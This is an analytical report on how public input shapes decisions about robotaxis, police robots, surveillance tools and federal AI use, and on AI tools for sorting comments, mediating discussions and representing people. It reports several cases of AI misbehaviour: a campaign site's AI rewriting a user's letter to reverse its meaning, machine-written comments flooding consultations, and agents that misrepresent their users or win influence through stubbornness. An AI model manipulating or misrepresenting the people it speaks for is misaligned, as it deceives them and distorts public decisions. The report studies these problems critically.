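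On the night of October 2 a human driver hit a woman downtown and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented information about their safety. DMV officials said Cruise had at first not shown them the part of the video with the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. The CPUC also suspended Cruise's permit. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, citing the cost and the competition.

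The objectors were right that Cruise's cars would keep obstructing emergency crews, and the incidents in August were of the kinds they had described. But nobody at the hearing had predicted that a car would fail to notice a person underneath it, as happened in the October crash, and the concealment was a failure of the company's managers. Cruise also didn't need the August vote to have that car on the street, because it could already run driverless cars downtown at night as long as it didn't charge. A refusal might have kept the fleet smaller, but it wouldn't have ruled out the crash.

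The objectors' stronger argument is that waiting would have been useful. If the commissioners had accepted Shiroma's date, they would have voted after the crash and the suspension, and would almost certainly have turned Cruise down. The timing was partly luck, since the crash could have come in December. But regulators are likely to learn more in any three months about a company that is having frequent minor incidents. The delay would have done only modest harm, because the companies could have kept running their existing free rides while they waited to charge for more.

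### Waymo after the vote

The CPUC had also approved Waymo over the same objections, and Waymo did well. In February 2026, it said it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas. In 2025, its researchers reported that its cars had about 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over nearly 57 million driverless miles than human drivers would be expected to have. Both figures come from the company, but the crash figure covers about 30 times as many miles as the city's 2023 estimate.

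The limits San Francisco wanted would probably have delayed some of this benefit. But the city had distinguished between the companies in its protest, where it said that most of the blocked streets did not involve Waymo and that it couldn't tell whether Waymo's cars were better or simply drove less. It repeated the distinction in its comments on the draft, but still objected to an approval without conditions. The performance data it asked for might have separated the two companies. Because the CPUC mainly checked whether each company had written an adequate safety plan, and both had, its procedure couldn't separate them.

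In its 2023 request for a rehearing, San Francisco warned that cars unable to cope with a power cut would be "a problem, not a solution". The warning came true in December 2025, when a large power cut darkened the city's traffic lights and many Waymo cars stopped in the street.

Waymo has since asked the CPUC to approve three expansions: Los Angeles and part of the San Francisco Peninsula (CPUC, 2024), San José and nearby areas (CPUC, 2025), and more of Northern and Southern California, including San Diego (CPUC, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026).

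| Request | Days from filing to approval | Protests | Supportive responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, San Francisco (2023) | 237 | 1 | 39 |
| Waymo, San Francisco (2023) | 241 | 1 | 38 |
| Waymo, Los Angeles and Peninsula (2024) | 42 | 5 | 81 |
| Waymo, San José (2025) | 54 | 0 | 23 |
| Waymo, more of California (2026) | 198 | 2 | 29 |

Public comment doesn't explain these differences, since the request with the most protests took the least time. In 2026 people had 20 days to respond to the original request and 10 more after Waymo added information in May, so the agency accepted comments for only 30 of the 198 days. Staff took 11 weeks to decide after the second period closed.

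The CPUC hasn't refused or limited any of these requests in response to a protest. It denied Los Angeles's request for a rehearing of the 2024 approval. In 2026 San Diego's transit agency argued that stalled cars could block its trolleys, that robotaxis would hurt taxi drivers, and that cities should have a say. Staff replied that the agency was trying to reopen the 2020 rules and should take its concerns to a new rulemaking. The CPUC had opened that rulemaking in August 2025, two years after it gave San Francisco similar advice. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) shows that participants were still answering preliminary questions in February 2026.

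San Diego's protest may still have had an effect. It cited the San Francisco power cut, and in May the staff asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions. The staff didn't credit the protest, and the power cut was well known, so they may have asked anyway.

### Rules that arrived later

The city's complaints were eventually reflected in state rules, which the DMV adopted in April 2026 after a long public process. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, and local emergency officials can electronically order driverless cars out of an area. Police can also cite a company when its car breaks a traffic law. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) says that officers could begin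 issuing these notices on July 1 and that companies have 72 hours to respond.

These rules address problems San Francisco raised with the CPUC in 2023, when firefighters complained that remote operators were slow and the city explained that police had no way to ticket a car without a driver. The Cruise crash also pushed lawmakers to act, so the rules were not due to the city alone. They took more than two and a half years, and the cars kept running during that time. Accepting that delay was arguably worthwhile in Waymo's case, but it would have been a mistake if Cruise had kept growing.

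San Francisco got its gradual approach sooner at the international airport, the one place where it controlled access. The city owns the airport, and Waymo (2025) notified the CPUC in September that the airport had given it a permit. The airport set three phases, beginning with a trained employee at the wheel and ending with paying passengers.

### Police robots and a vote reversed in a week

In San Francisco, the public had also influenced a decision much faster. California law requires police to have their military equipment policies approved by local elected officials at a public meeting. On November 29, 2022, the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 for a policy that let police kill with robots, probably ones carrying explosives, when lives were at imminent risk and other options wouldn't work. Police in Dallas had killed a gunman this way in 2016. The robots were remote-controlled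 machines, mostly for bomb disposal, so the case is only loosely about AI, but many residents reacted to the idea of armed robots in general.

The news spread around the world. Dozens of community groups signed a letter against the policy, and supervisors who had voted no joined protesters at City Hall. One supervisor who had voted yes said publicly he regretted it. City ordinances need two votes, and the second is usually a formality, but on December 6 the board voted 8 to 3 to prohibit the robots from using deadly force for now and sent the question back to a committee.

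The reversal took seven days, and the protests clearly contributed to it. This was easier than usual because the supervisors were elected and had full power over the policy, the question was simple enough for anyone to understand, and the police had no armed robots waiting to be used, so postponing the decision would do little harm. If the police had needed the robots that week, the supervisors might have been less willing to wait.

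It is less clear whether they made a better decision. The protesters were no more representative than the speakers at the robotaxi hearing, and they brought little new evidence. Police argued that a robot might someday stop a mass shooter without risking an officer's life. That is possible, but such situations are rare. But the question was mostly about what kind of force people will accept, so strong public opposition was relevant in itself.

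### Hearings before police buy surveillance tools

Some cities require a public process for every new surveillance technology. Usually the police write a report on its effects and a policy for its use, an advisory board reviews them, and the city council votes after a public hearing. Saxena, Chambers and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation*, count at least 20 places with such laws by 2021. They say the laws have slowed police purchases and brought community leaders into reviews that are normally secret, but do not measure the delay or how often councils refuse. There appears to be no national data on either, so the evidence comes from individual cities.

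Councils seem to approve most of what police ask for, sometimes against the advice of their own advisory boards. San Diego police presented a plan for about 500 streetlight cameras with license plate readers in March 2023. The city's privacy board advised against it, but the council approved it in August. Oakland's council approved a contract for license plate cameras in December 2025 after its privacy commission had declined to support it, though the council added limits on sharing the data. But in December 2024, Nashville's council fell one vote short of approving software that would have connected private security cameras to the police.

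Counting refusals probably understates the effect of these laws, because police may drop a plan they expect the council to reject or write a stricter policy before the hearing. A high approval rate could mean that the council is rubber-stamping requests or that the police have learned what it will accept. Comparing the first draft of each policy with the version the council adopted would help show which explanation is right, as would interviewing officers about tools they decided not to request.

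New York City's law is weaker. Its police must publish a draft policy and take comments for 45 days before using a new surveillance tool, but the department itself decides what to do with the comments. The process resembles notice-and-comment rulemaking, but without the threat of a court striking down the policy because it was poorly explained.

Reviews under these laws can also fail to identify AI. Young, Katell and Krafft studied Seattle's ordinance in 2019 and found that city employees sometimes didn't recognize that a tool under review relied on algorithms or machine learning. Residents can't ask useful questions about a system's errors if employees don't report that the system makes automated judgments.

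Complaints about delay have already weakened some of the laws. San Diego narrowed its ordinance in 2024 after finding that it had hundreds of existing technologies to review. In March of that year, San Francisco voters passed Proposition E, which lets police use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy to the supervisors. The police can then continue unless the supervisors vote to stop them. Police can therefore try a tool quickly, but opponents have to assemble a majority against something already in use. The process would have been just as fast if permission ended after a year unless the supervisors renewed it.

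### Federal agencies

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its effects. Where appropriate, the agency must also seek and consider feedback from end users and the public. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply. Their chief AI officers can waive a requirement, and limited pilot projects are exempt.

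Under this wording, an agency could collect feedback on a benefits system without hearing from a single claimant, because the end user may be the caseworker who reads the system's output. The Biden administration's earlier memorandum specifically mentioned affected communities.

In annual inventories of their AI systems, agencies report how they sought feedback, usually by choosing from categories such as usability testing, customer surveys, requests for comment and public meetings. An answer like "usability testing" doesn't show who took part or whether the agency changed anything. The compliance plans agencies published in 2025 mostly describe internal boards and procedures.

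The inventories can at least show when an agency skipped a step. In January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security listed Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration officers use to identify people by their faces, as high-impact and already in use. Immigration and Customs Enforcement was still working on its impact assessment, which the memorandum requires before deployment. The public had first learned about the app from leaked emails the previous summer. One case doesn't show how agencies behave in general, but this one is worrying because people stopped on the street can't choose which app the officer uses.

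### Scoring the cases

The table applies the five tests of meaningful input to each case.

| | Robotaxi approvals, 2023 | Police robots, 2022 | Surveillance ordinances | Memorandum M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options open | Barely | Yes | Usually, but less so in San Francisco since 2024 | Required in principle |
| Representative | No | No | Mostly no | Unclear |
| Informed | Partly, with key data missing | Yes, on a simple question | Often, though reports can miss AI | Unclear |
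| Answered with reasons | Yes, in detail | Partly | Varies | Little evidence |
| Traceable change | A short delay and perhaps some wording | Yes, a complete reversal | Conditions and a few refusals | Little evidence |

The CPUC gave the most thorough written answers, but its decision came closest to rubber-stamping. Many of its reasons explained why it wouldn't consider an objection, which formally counts as answering with reasons but does little for the people objecting. The term "rubber-stamping" fits the decisions on local control and fleet size, which the CPUC treated as closed questions from the start, better than the decision on the safety plans, which someone might have shown to be inadequate.

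The length of the process had little to do with its influence. San Francisco's agencies changed almost nothing in eight months, while protesters against police robots got the supervisors to reverse their decision within a week. The protesters succeeded largely because the supervisors accepted that the decision was theirs to make and had already scheduled a second vote. Few other decisions will attract that much attention in a week, but a required second vote is easy to copy, and it gives people who missed the first one a last chance to object.

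## Can AI tools make public input faster without distorting it?

Organizers can use AI to sort public comments, mediate a discussion, or speak for people who aren't there, and each use shortens a different delay.

| Use | What the AI does | Delay it shortens | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Groups written comments by theme | Reading after comments close | Hear about the proposal and write |
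| Mediating | Drafts statements the group might accept, then revises them | Scheduling meetings and agreeing on a text | Write, read the drafts and respond |
| Representing | Interviews a person, then argues for them | Waiting for people to find time | Answer a few questions |

None of these tools recruits a balanced group of participants, which usually takes weeks when a government sets up a citizens' assembly.

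### Sorting comments

The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI, a team that builds software for government departments, developed a tool called Consult to sort the responses. According to the team's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), the software reads the answers to a question and proposes a list of themes, which officials edit. A language model then matches each answer to one or more themes. Officials can see on a dashboard how common each theme is and read the original answers.

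In 2025 a review of water regulation in England and Wales used the AI tool Consult to sort more than 50,000 responses. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, the sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and experts needed 22 hours to check the results. But the Independent Water Commission's *Summary of Responses to the Call for Evidence* shows that people had eight weeks to respond, and faster sorting did not shorten that period. When the deadline for a decision is fixed, the main benefit of faster sorting is that an agency could accept comments until a few days before it decides.

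In the Incubator's largest test, 125 reviewers checked 87,738 answers about a plan to change health and disability benefits. In the main phase, they left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of answers. When two reviewers checked the same answer, they chose identical themes 65% of the time. The Incubator concluded that reviewers agreed with Consult more often than they agreed with each other.

That comparison is biased toward the tool because reviewers saw Consult's themes on the screen and changed them only if they disagreed. If two reviewers each correct a quarter of the answers, but not the same quarter, both will match Consult more often than they match each other. The reviewers also spent a median of only 19 seconds per answer. A fairer test would have people sort the answers before seeing Consult's choices.

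The government also publicized a finding from the water review that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison favors Consult because matching either of two groups is easier than matching a particular one. Consult still did better on F1, a common accuracy score that runs from 0 to 1, but by a much smaller margin. It scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, which scored 0.74 against each other.

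In the benefits test, reviewers added themes almost three times as often as they removed them, so most of Consult's mistakes were omissions. These barely affected which themes came out as most common, though the check on rankings excluded any theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of answers. Consult performed about equally well on answers from disabled and nondisabled people.

Rare themes may be the ones an agency most needs to hear. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, imagines 10,000 comments on a transit plan, of which 200 concern its effect on one immigrant neighborhood. A summary might group them under "community impact" or omit them. They make up 2% of the total, so they would also fall below the threshold in the Incubator's check.

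In the United States, agencies must answer significant comments however rare they are, so counting themes doesn't satisfy the law. Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Former federal officials have warned that courts may overturn actions in which agencies relied on AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). A safer way to use a sorting tool would be to group near-identical comments so that staff have time to read every distinct argument.

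Britain's technology department, DSIT, said in the press release *Government-built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* that departments would soon use the tool, Consult, on major consultations without officials reviewing every response. Officials would still check the themes and how responses were sorted. An English court may have to decide whether this counts as conscientiously taking the responses into account. In the water review, staff used the tool but also read the responses from "stakeholders" in detail. If most of those stakeholders were organizations, the responses that staff did not read in detail came mainly from individuals.

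### Comments written by machines

AI has also made comments much easier to write. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a language model to submit 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Medicaid in Idaho. They made up more than half of the comments the federal government received. Volunteers couldn't tell them from comments by people, even though language models were much weaker then than they are now. Weiss told the government what he had done and withdrew the comments.

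In a more recent case with higher stakes, Southern California's air quality board voted 7 to 5 in June 2025 against rules to phase down gas heaters. Its staff had estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths. The board had received more than 20,000 opposing emails through CiviClick, which advertises itself as an AI-powered advocacy platform, although it isn't clear that AI wrote them. Agenda items usually attract fewer than ten comments, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation.

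Staff became suspicious, partly because one email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule his agency had written. They contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, three knew nothing about the messages sent in their names. Five replies are too few to show how many of the 20,000 messages were false. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive denies using AI in this campaign. The board also faced opposition from nearly 40 local governments, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge the rules in court. But two votes would have reversed the result, so the emails may have mattered.

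AI can also distort what a real person wants to say. In August 2026 Rachel Antell visited a campaign website that offered to help Californians write to their attorney general, who was suing to stop Paramount from taking over Warner Bros. Discovery. She typed a short message thanking him for trying to block the merger. In *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’*, Antell (2026) says the site's AI rewrote her message to ask him to stop opposing the deal. She noticed the change, but a less attentive person might have sent the revised message.

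Comment counts can be inflated without AI. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on Regulations.gov, the main US site for commenting on rules, could state that the comment represented up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to its public count. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe a test in which they raised one count from 310 to more than a million. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants that received about 164,000.

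An agency can protect itself fairly well from fake comments by judging the arguments and ignoring how many comments make them. A claim that a robotaxi can't detect a fire hose is true or false no matter who wrote it. Personal testimony is harder to judge, because a claimant's account of losing her benefits is useful only if it's true, and an agency with a week to decide has little time to check. It would do better to interview people it finds in its own records than to authenticate thousands of emails.

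### Mediating a discussion

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in the journal *Science* in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works with small groups in this order:

1. Each participant writes an opinion on a question.
2. A language model drafts several statements that the group might accept.
3. Another model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and a voting rule uses these rankings to choose one.
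4. The participants criticize the chosen statement, and the system revises it.

The researchers tested the machine with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their opinions moved closer together. The human mediators were other recruits, not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine could replace a trained facilitator. The better statements also included points from people in the minority, which is encouraging because a machine designed to produce agreement could easily leave them out.

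A mediator like this can spare a group the work of scheduling meetings and arguing over wording. But *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) points out that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

Governments have started to use AI in public discussions, but most of the evidence so far is about how many people these efforts reached. Washington, D.C.'s technology office used a platform called Deliberation.io in 2025. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) cites this as an example of AI helping public discourse but gives no results. California's program, Engaged California, began with how to rebuild after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyze more than 4,000 long responses about a land-use dispute. Weinberg is probably right that a city government could not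 have managed this before, but that doesn't show whether the analysis changed the city's decision.

Weinberg also warns that AI summaries tend to make people sound more united than they are. For example, a split over whether to fund rural clinics or urban hospitals could be summarized as broad agreement on "expanding healthcare infrastructure". This would be a serious error in a deployment decision, where a panel divided over whether to use a system at all might appear to agree on using it responsibly. He suggests showing participants how the tool categorized what they said and letting them report mistakes. An organizer could do this in a day or two with 40 people, but it would be much harder with 40,000.

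Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, used AI to help people accept a decision they had opposed. Their AI interviewer held more than 90 spoken interviews of 45 minutes each in two days, which would have taken one human interviewer about two weeks. In an experiment with 181 people, some participants could then explore a chart of other people's positions and hear them describe their experiences. These participants considered the decisions more legitimate and trusted the process more, even though the decisions went against every participant's stated preferences. They weren't consistently more willing to engage with the others.

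People who lose a vote may well accept the result more readily once they understand why others disagreed. But a company could get the same benefit from a consultation it never intended to follow. Higher trust is therefore weak evidence that a consultation was meaningful, unless someone can also show that it changed the decision.

### Agents that speak for people

In November 2026, Anthis and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested a more radical approach in which an AI agent interviews a person and then represents them in a discussion with other people's agents. Each agent sends one message per round, and a separate AI drafts a policy and revises it in response to their arguments. People give a few minutes of their time and can be represented in many more discussions than they could attend.

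The researchers first had agents representing simulated people write rules for groups of AI agents. In 90% of cases, the simulated people found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy, but in 69% of cases they also found it in the policy of a group they had no part in. More than 900 of the 1,000 policies required human approval for some actions. General rules evidently gave the agents little to disagree about, so the researchers had them divide a budget among four priorities instead, where more money for one meant less for the others.

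They then recruited 746 people, chosen to match the US population on age, gender, race and political affiliation. Each tried three processes in random order, on randomly chosen topics such as deepfakes or privacy:

- In direct discussion, the person debated with four AI agents that played other members of the public.
- In the agent process, an AI interviewed the person and spoke for them in such a debate.
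- In the single-AI process, one AI interviewed the person and wrote the budget alone, using four mock interviews to supply other views.

People liked direct discussion most, rating it 7.6 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.9 for the agents and 6.1 for the single AI. The study reports that the agents closed 68% of the gap between the single AI and direct discussion for satisfaction, and 82% for fairness. The other two percentages follow from its results. The table shows how far each process beat the single AI, in standard deviations.

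| Measure | Agents | Direct discussion | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Final comparison of all three | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction ratings during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Perceived fairness | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

The 68% figure is the most favorable of the three satisfaction results. The fairness result is stronger because the remaining difference between the agents and direct discussion was not statistically significant.

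None of the processes involved several people talking to each other. Participants split evenly when asked to compare agents with a discussion among humans, but they had not tried such a discussion in the study. The results therefore can't show how agents compare with a citizens' jury.

They also don't show that the agents reached better decisions. A person can be pleased with a wasteful budget, and there was no correct budget to compare it with. The participants had nothing at stake, either. Someone whose benefits depended on the outcome might be less willing to let an AI argue for them.

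Participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately. But one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled," and others felt they had lost control. People changed their own views by an average of 13.9 percentage points of the budget when an agent spoke for them, compared with 15.4 in direct discussion. That difference is small, but one purpose of deliberation is to let people reconsider, and they have less chance to do so when they are absent.

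### What gives an agent influence

The researchers also ran 5,947 budget discussions among agents representing simulated people, randomly varying the agents' instructions. They measured each simulated person's influence by how similar the group's final budget was to the one that person wanted. To score similarity, they added up the differences between the two budgets, halved the total and subtracted it from 100.

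Suppose a person wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 30, 30, 20 and 20. The budgets differ by ten points on the first priority and ten on the last, for a total of 20. The similarity score is 100 minus half that total, or 90. Identical budgets would score 100, and budgets that funded entirely different priorities would score 0.

Agents had more influence when instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. They also had more influence when they spoke later in a round. Instructions to argue more analytically made no significant difference. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those running on Mistral Large had the least.

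In a second set of 6,000 discussions, using only Google's Gemini models, having an agent in the discussion brought the final budget 6.2 points closer to a person's wishes than the budgets of other groups on the same topic. Each additional ten words per message added 0.36 points, and each one-point drop in cooperativeness on a ten-point scale added 0.34. If those effects are steady across the range, raising the limit from five words to 100 would add about 3.4 points and going from the most cooperative setting to the least would add about 3.1, which together is slightly more than the gain from having an agent at all.

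An organizer could fix some of this by giving every agent the same model, the same number of words and a random place in the speaking order. Stubbornness is harder to equalize because some people do hold stronger views. People also have a reason to ask for a stubborn agent, since participants with less cooperative agents were more likely to prefer the agent process to speaking for themselves. If everyone asked for one, nobody would gain an advantage and the discussion might become useless. Eighty percent of participants also said they were moderately or extremely concerned about manipulation.

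### Habermolt

Low and colleagues put agents into public use on a website called Habermolt. When they wrote about it in May 2026, its 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions. Each user talks to an agent, which records their views in a memory file. The agent can then join discussions without asking the user, or interview them about the topic first. The agents propose statements and rank them, and users can correct anything their agent has said.

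The agents' opinions were too similar when the agents acted on their own. On a scale where 1 means maximum similarity, opinions that agents wrote from memory had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent first interviewed its user about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. More information about a user didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and similar wording doesn't prove that an agent misrepresented its user, but the pattern suggests that some of the views came from the models rather than the users.

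An AI agent that knows a tenant's general politics may not know that she works nights and worries about a face scanner failing in a dark lobby. This is a good reason to interview people about each decision, even though it takes some of their time.

Another drawback of Habermolt's process for choosing a statement was that the results were vague. Low and colleagues compared the process with nine alternatives, using other AI models as judges. Habermolt's statements matched the agents' views best, but scored only about 2 out of 5 for how easily someone could act on them. A single AI told to be specific scored between 3 and 4, but its statements were less representative. People can produce vague statements too, as the Belgian citizens' panel on AI did with its nine broadly worded messages.

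Of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one, although Habermolt emailed users each week about something their agent had done. The rest may have been satisfied, or they may not have looked. An organizer who wants to rely on agents should therefore ask each person to approve a short statement before the discussion starts, instead of relying on them to correct it later.

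### Confidential information

Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could discuss information that companies and governments can't share with the public. This would make it easier to consult people about an unreleased model, whose test results may be secret. A company could interview people about the risks they would accept, let their agents read the test results on a secure computer, and release only the agents' conclusions. The researchers did not test this.

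The people represented couldn't check which documents the company had supplied, whether their agent had understood them, or why it had given way on a point they cared about. If the company ran the agents, its model might be representing the public in a discussion about whether to release that model's successor. Even an honest company would struggle to prove that it hadn't influenced the result.

Few people on Habermolt check their agents even when they can, which makes this objection seem a little weaker. But a few careful users can find a fault that affects everyone, and secrecy prevents them from doing so. An independent auditor could read the transcripts instead and confirm that the company had supplied the right documents and given fair instructions. The auditor would still have to guess whether a particular person would have accepted a particular compromise.

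British courts have faced a similar problem in national security cases. When the evidence is secret, a lawyer called a special advocate can see it and argue for the person concerned, but generally can't discuss the case with them afterwards. In 2009 the country's highest court ruled that people subject to control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects, must know enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions. By that standard, a company would have to tell people the main test results and the choices under discussion before their agents took part. It could then ask those people many of the questions directly.

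## How much delay is public input worth?

AI tools can shorten parts of a consultation, but asking people about a decision will usually still take days or weeks. Legal scholars have argued for decades, mostly about US regulations, over whether this time is well spent, and researchers have tested some of their claims.

### The argument over procedure

Bagley (2019) argues in *The Procedure Fetish* that American lawyers, especially liberal ones, put too much faith in procedure, and that administrative law "could achieve more by doing less." Republicans in Congress who want less regulation keep proposing more procedure, such as hearings with cross-examination for major rules, because they expect agencies to get stuck or give up. Democrats oppose these bills for the same reason, but rarely ask whether existing procedures have the same effect. Bagley thinks many do. Defenders say that procedures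 make agencies legitimate and stop industry from controlling them, but he calls this largely a myth.

Many of the rules Bagley would reconsider have little to do with public input, such as White House review of regulations, nationwide court orders against invalid ones, and judges' habit of throwing out a decision because of a procedural mistake. If Congress got rid of all these, agencies could still ask people what they think. But he also criticizes the demands that courts have added to notice-and-comment.

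The abundance movement makes a similar case about building things. Its best-known book is *Abundance* (2025), by the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson. As Feinstein and Walters summarize the argument in *Valuing Administrative Democracy*, the United States builds too little housing, clean power and high-speed rail, partly because powerful and determined opponents have so many formal chances to object. The movement would reduce those chances so that more gets built. Some critics accuse it of wanting to abolish public participation. Feinstein and Walters think it has identified a real trade-off but hasn't worked out where the balance should be.

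How well this argument applies to AI depends on whether the system is already in use during the wait. Consultation delays a release if the company needs approval first. But if the company can release freely and a regulator must consult before restricting the system, the consultation delays the restriction while people remain exposed. Bagley's warning is most useful in the second case. California's robotaxis, for example, stayed on the road while the state wrote new rules for them.

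Defenders of participation say it gives officials information they lack and makes the losing side more willing to accept the result. Some also say people have a right to be heard on decisions that affect them, even if hearing them improves nothing. An official can weigh the first two benefits against the drawbacks of delay. A right is harder to give up for speed, but respecting it need not take long, as the English case about children in care showed.

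### Does participation cause the delay?

Scholars who think procedure has made rulemaking slow and expensive call the problem "ossification". Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, looked for it at the Interior Department, which manages federal land and wildlife. They compared rules from 1950 to 1975 with rules from 1976 to 1990, when the courts, Congress and the White House had supposedly made the process much harder. The average time from proposal to final rule differed only slightly. Most of the 2,718 rules took less than a year, and the vast majority took less than two. The same researchers looked at all federal agencies since 1983 in *Delay In Notice and Comment Rulemaking* and again found no sign that procedure systematically held them back.

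Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that they had started measuring too late in the process. He cites a study of 90 EPA rules in which work averaged four years before the proposal and a year and a half after it. Agencies take so long over a proposal partly because courts may reject a final rule that the proposal didn't foreshadow, or one that relies on studies the agency hadn't disclosed. Pierce also says that the courts' demands began well before 1975, so the comparison was between two slow periods. In his view, ossification affects the hundred or so rules a year that are controversial and have large economic effects, and routine rules were never the problem.

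Pierce is right about the clock, but he doesn't show how much of the earlier work was due to procedure. An agency would need some of those four years to study the problem even if nobody could comment or sue. He also suggests that most of the Interior Department's rules may really have taken six to eight years, but he gets this figure by applying the EPA's ratio to rules that were mostly much less contentious, and he argues elsewhere that the two kinds are very different.

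Pierce acknowledges that nobody had systematically studied a large sample of major rules. Most of the evidence consists of individual rules that took many years. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) explains that such cases can't settle the question, since a rule may be late because of White House review or because officials disagreed or didn't know what to do.

Some delay is deliberate. Potter (2017) argues in *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking* that agencies hurry to finish rules when the political climate is favorable and hold them back when it isn't. *A Race for the Regs* found that agencies finish rules faster when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, and faster still when Congress has set a deadline.

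The evidence suggests that preparing for a lawsuit takes longer than listening to the public. Public comment took up only a small part of the time California spent on its 2026 decision about Waymo's expansion, and the FDA's public meeting on Pfizer's vaccine probably added little delay. A quick consultation might therefore save a lot of time by limiting lawsuits over small omissions. But agencies answer comments because they could be sued, so a quick consultation would need some other way to make officials respond.

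### Negotiated rulemaking

In the 1980s, some reformers thought more participation could make rulemaking faster. In negotiated rulemaking, an agency forms a committee of companies, citizen groups and its own staff before it proposes a rule. If the committee agrees on a text, the agency normally proposes it and takes public comments as usual. The reformers expected people who had helped write a rule to raise fewer objections and file fewer lawsuits.

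Negotiating rules seems to have saved the EPA little or no time. An early study found that four negotiated rules had taken an average of 778 days, compared with 1,108 for the agency's substantial rules in general, but those four had been unusually quick. Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, examined all 12 negotiated rules the EPA had finished and found that they averaged 1,013 days. Three more were still pending, and if the EPA had finished them at the end of 1996, the average would have been 1,129 days, slightly longer than for ordinary rules.

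Coglianese's method probably favored negotiation. He started counting when the agency announced its plan to form a committee, which left out several months of preparation that the earlier study had included. Philip Harter, a leading advocate of negotiation, objected that events outside the negotiations had delayed some rules. For example, Congress rewrote the Clean Air Act while the EPA was working on a rule about chemical leaks. Coglianese answered that new laws delay ordinary rules too. Fifteen rules are a small sample, but *Citizen Participation in Rulemaking* (Coglianese 2006) cites a later study by other researchers that also found no time savings.

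Negotiation did not prevent lawsuits either. Coglianese found that opponents challenged six of the 12 rules in court, a higher rate than for EPA rules overall. In a less formal negotiation in 1991, environmental groups and the owners of a power plant near the Grand Canyon agreed to cut its sulfur emissions by 90%. Five irrigation districts that bought the plant's electricity hadn't taken part, and they sued because they expected higher prices. They lost, but the court's decision came a year and a half after the EPA issued the rule.

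These results disappointed the reformers, but they also count against the claim that participation causes delay. The EPA added months of intensive meetings with outsiders, and its rules took about as long as before. The meetings may have replaced work that staff would otherwise have done alone. But they took much more of officials' time while they lasted, which would be a serious problem for a small AI regulator with several models to review. The fastest of the 35 negotiated rules that federal agencies had completed, about drawbridges in Chicago, still took 179 days.

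### How long people say they would wait

Bagley doubts that ordinary people care much about administrative procedure. Feinstein, of the University of Pennsylvania's business school, and Walters, a law professor at Texas A&M, tested this in two experiments. In the first, 4,050 people read that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was considering raising the retirement age for airline pilots from 65 to 75. Each person read about one of nine procedures, assigned at random, and then answered eight questions, such as how fair, accountable and trustworthy the agency was. The researchers averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7.

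| What the FAA did | Average score |
|---|---|
| Decided without outside participation | 4.42 |
| Invited comments | 4.57 |
| Had an official "public advocate" comment | 4.75 |
| Convened a mini-public | 4.76 |
| Public advocate, plus comments from anyone | 4.78 |
| Mini-public, plus comments | 4.82 |
| Convened stakeholders | 4.88 |
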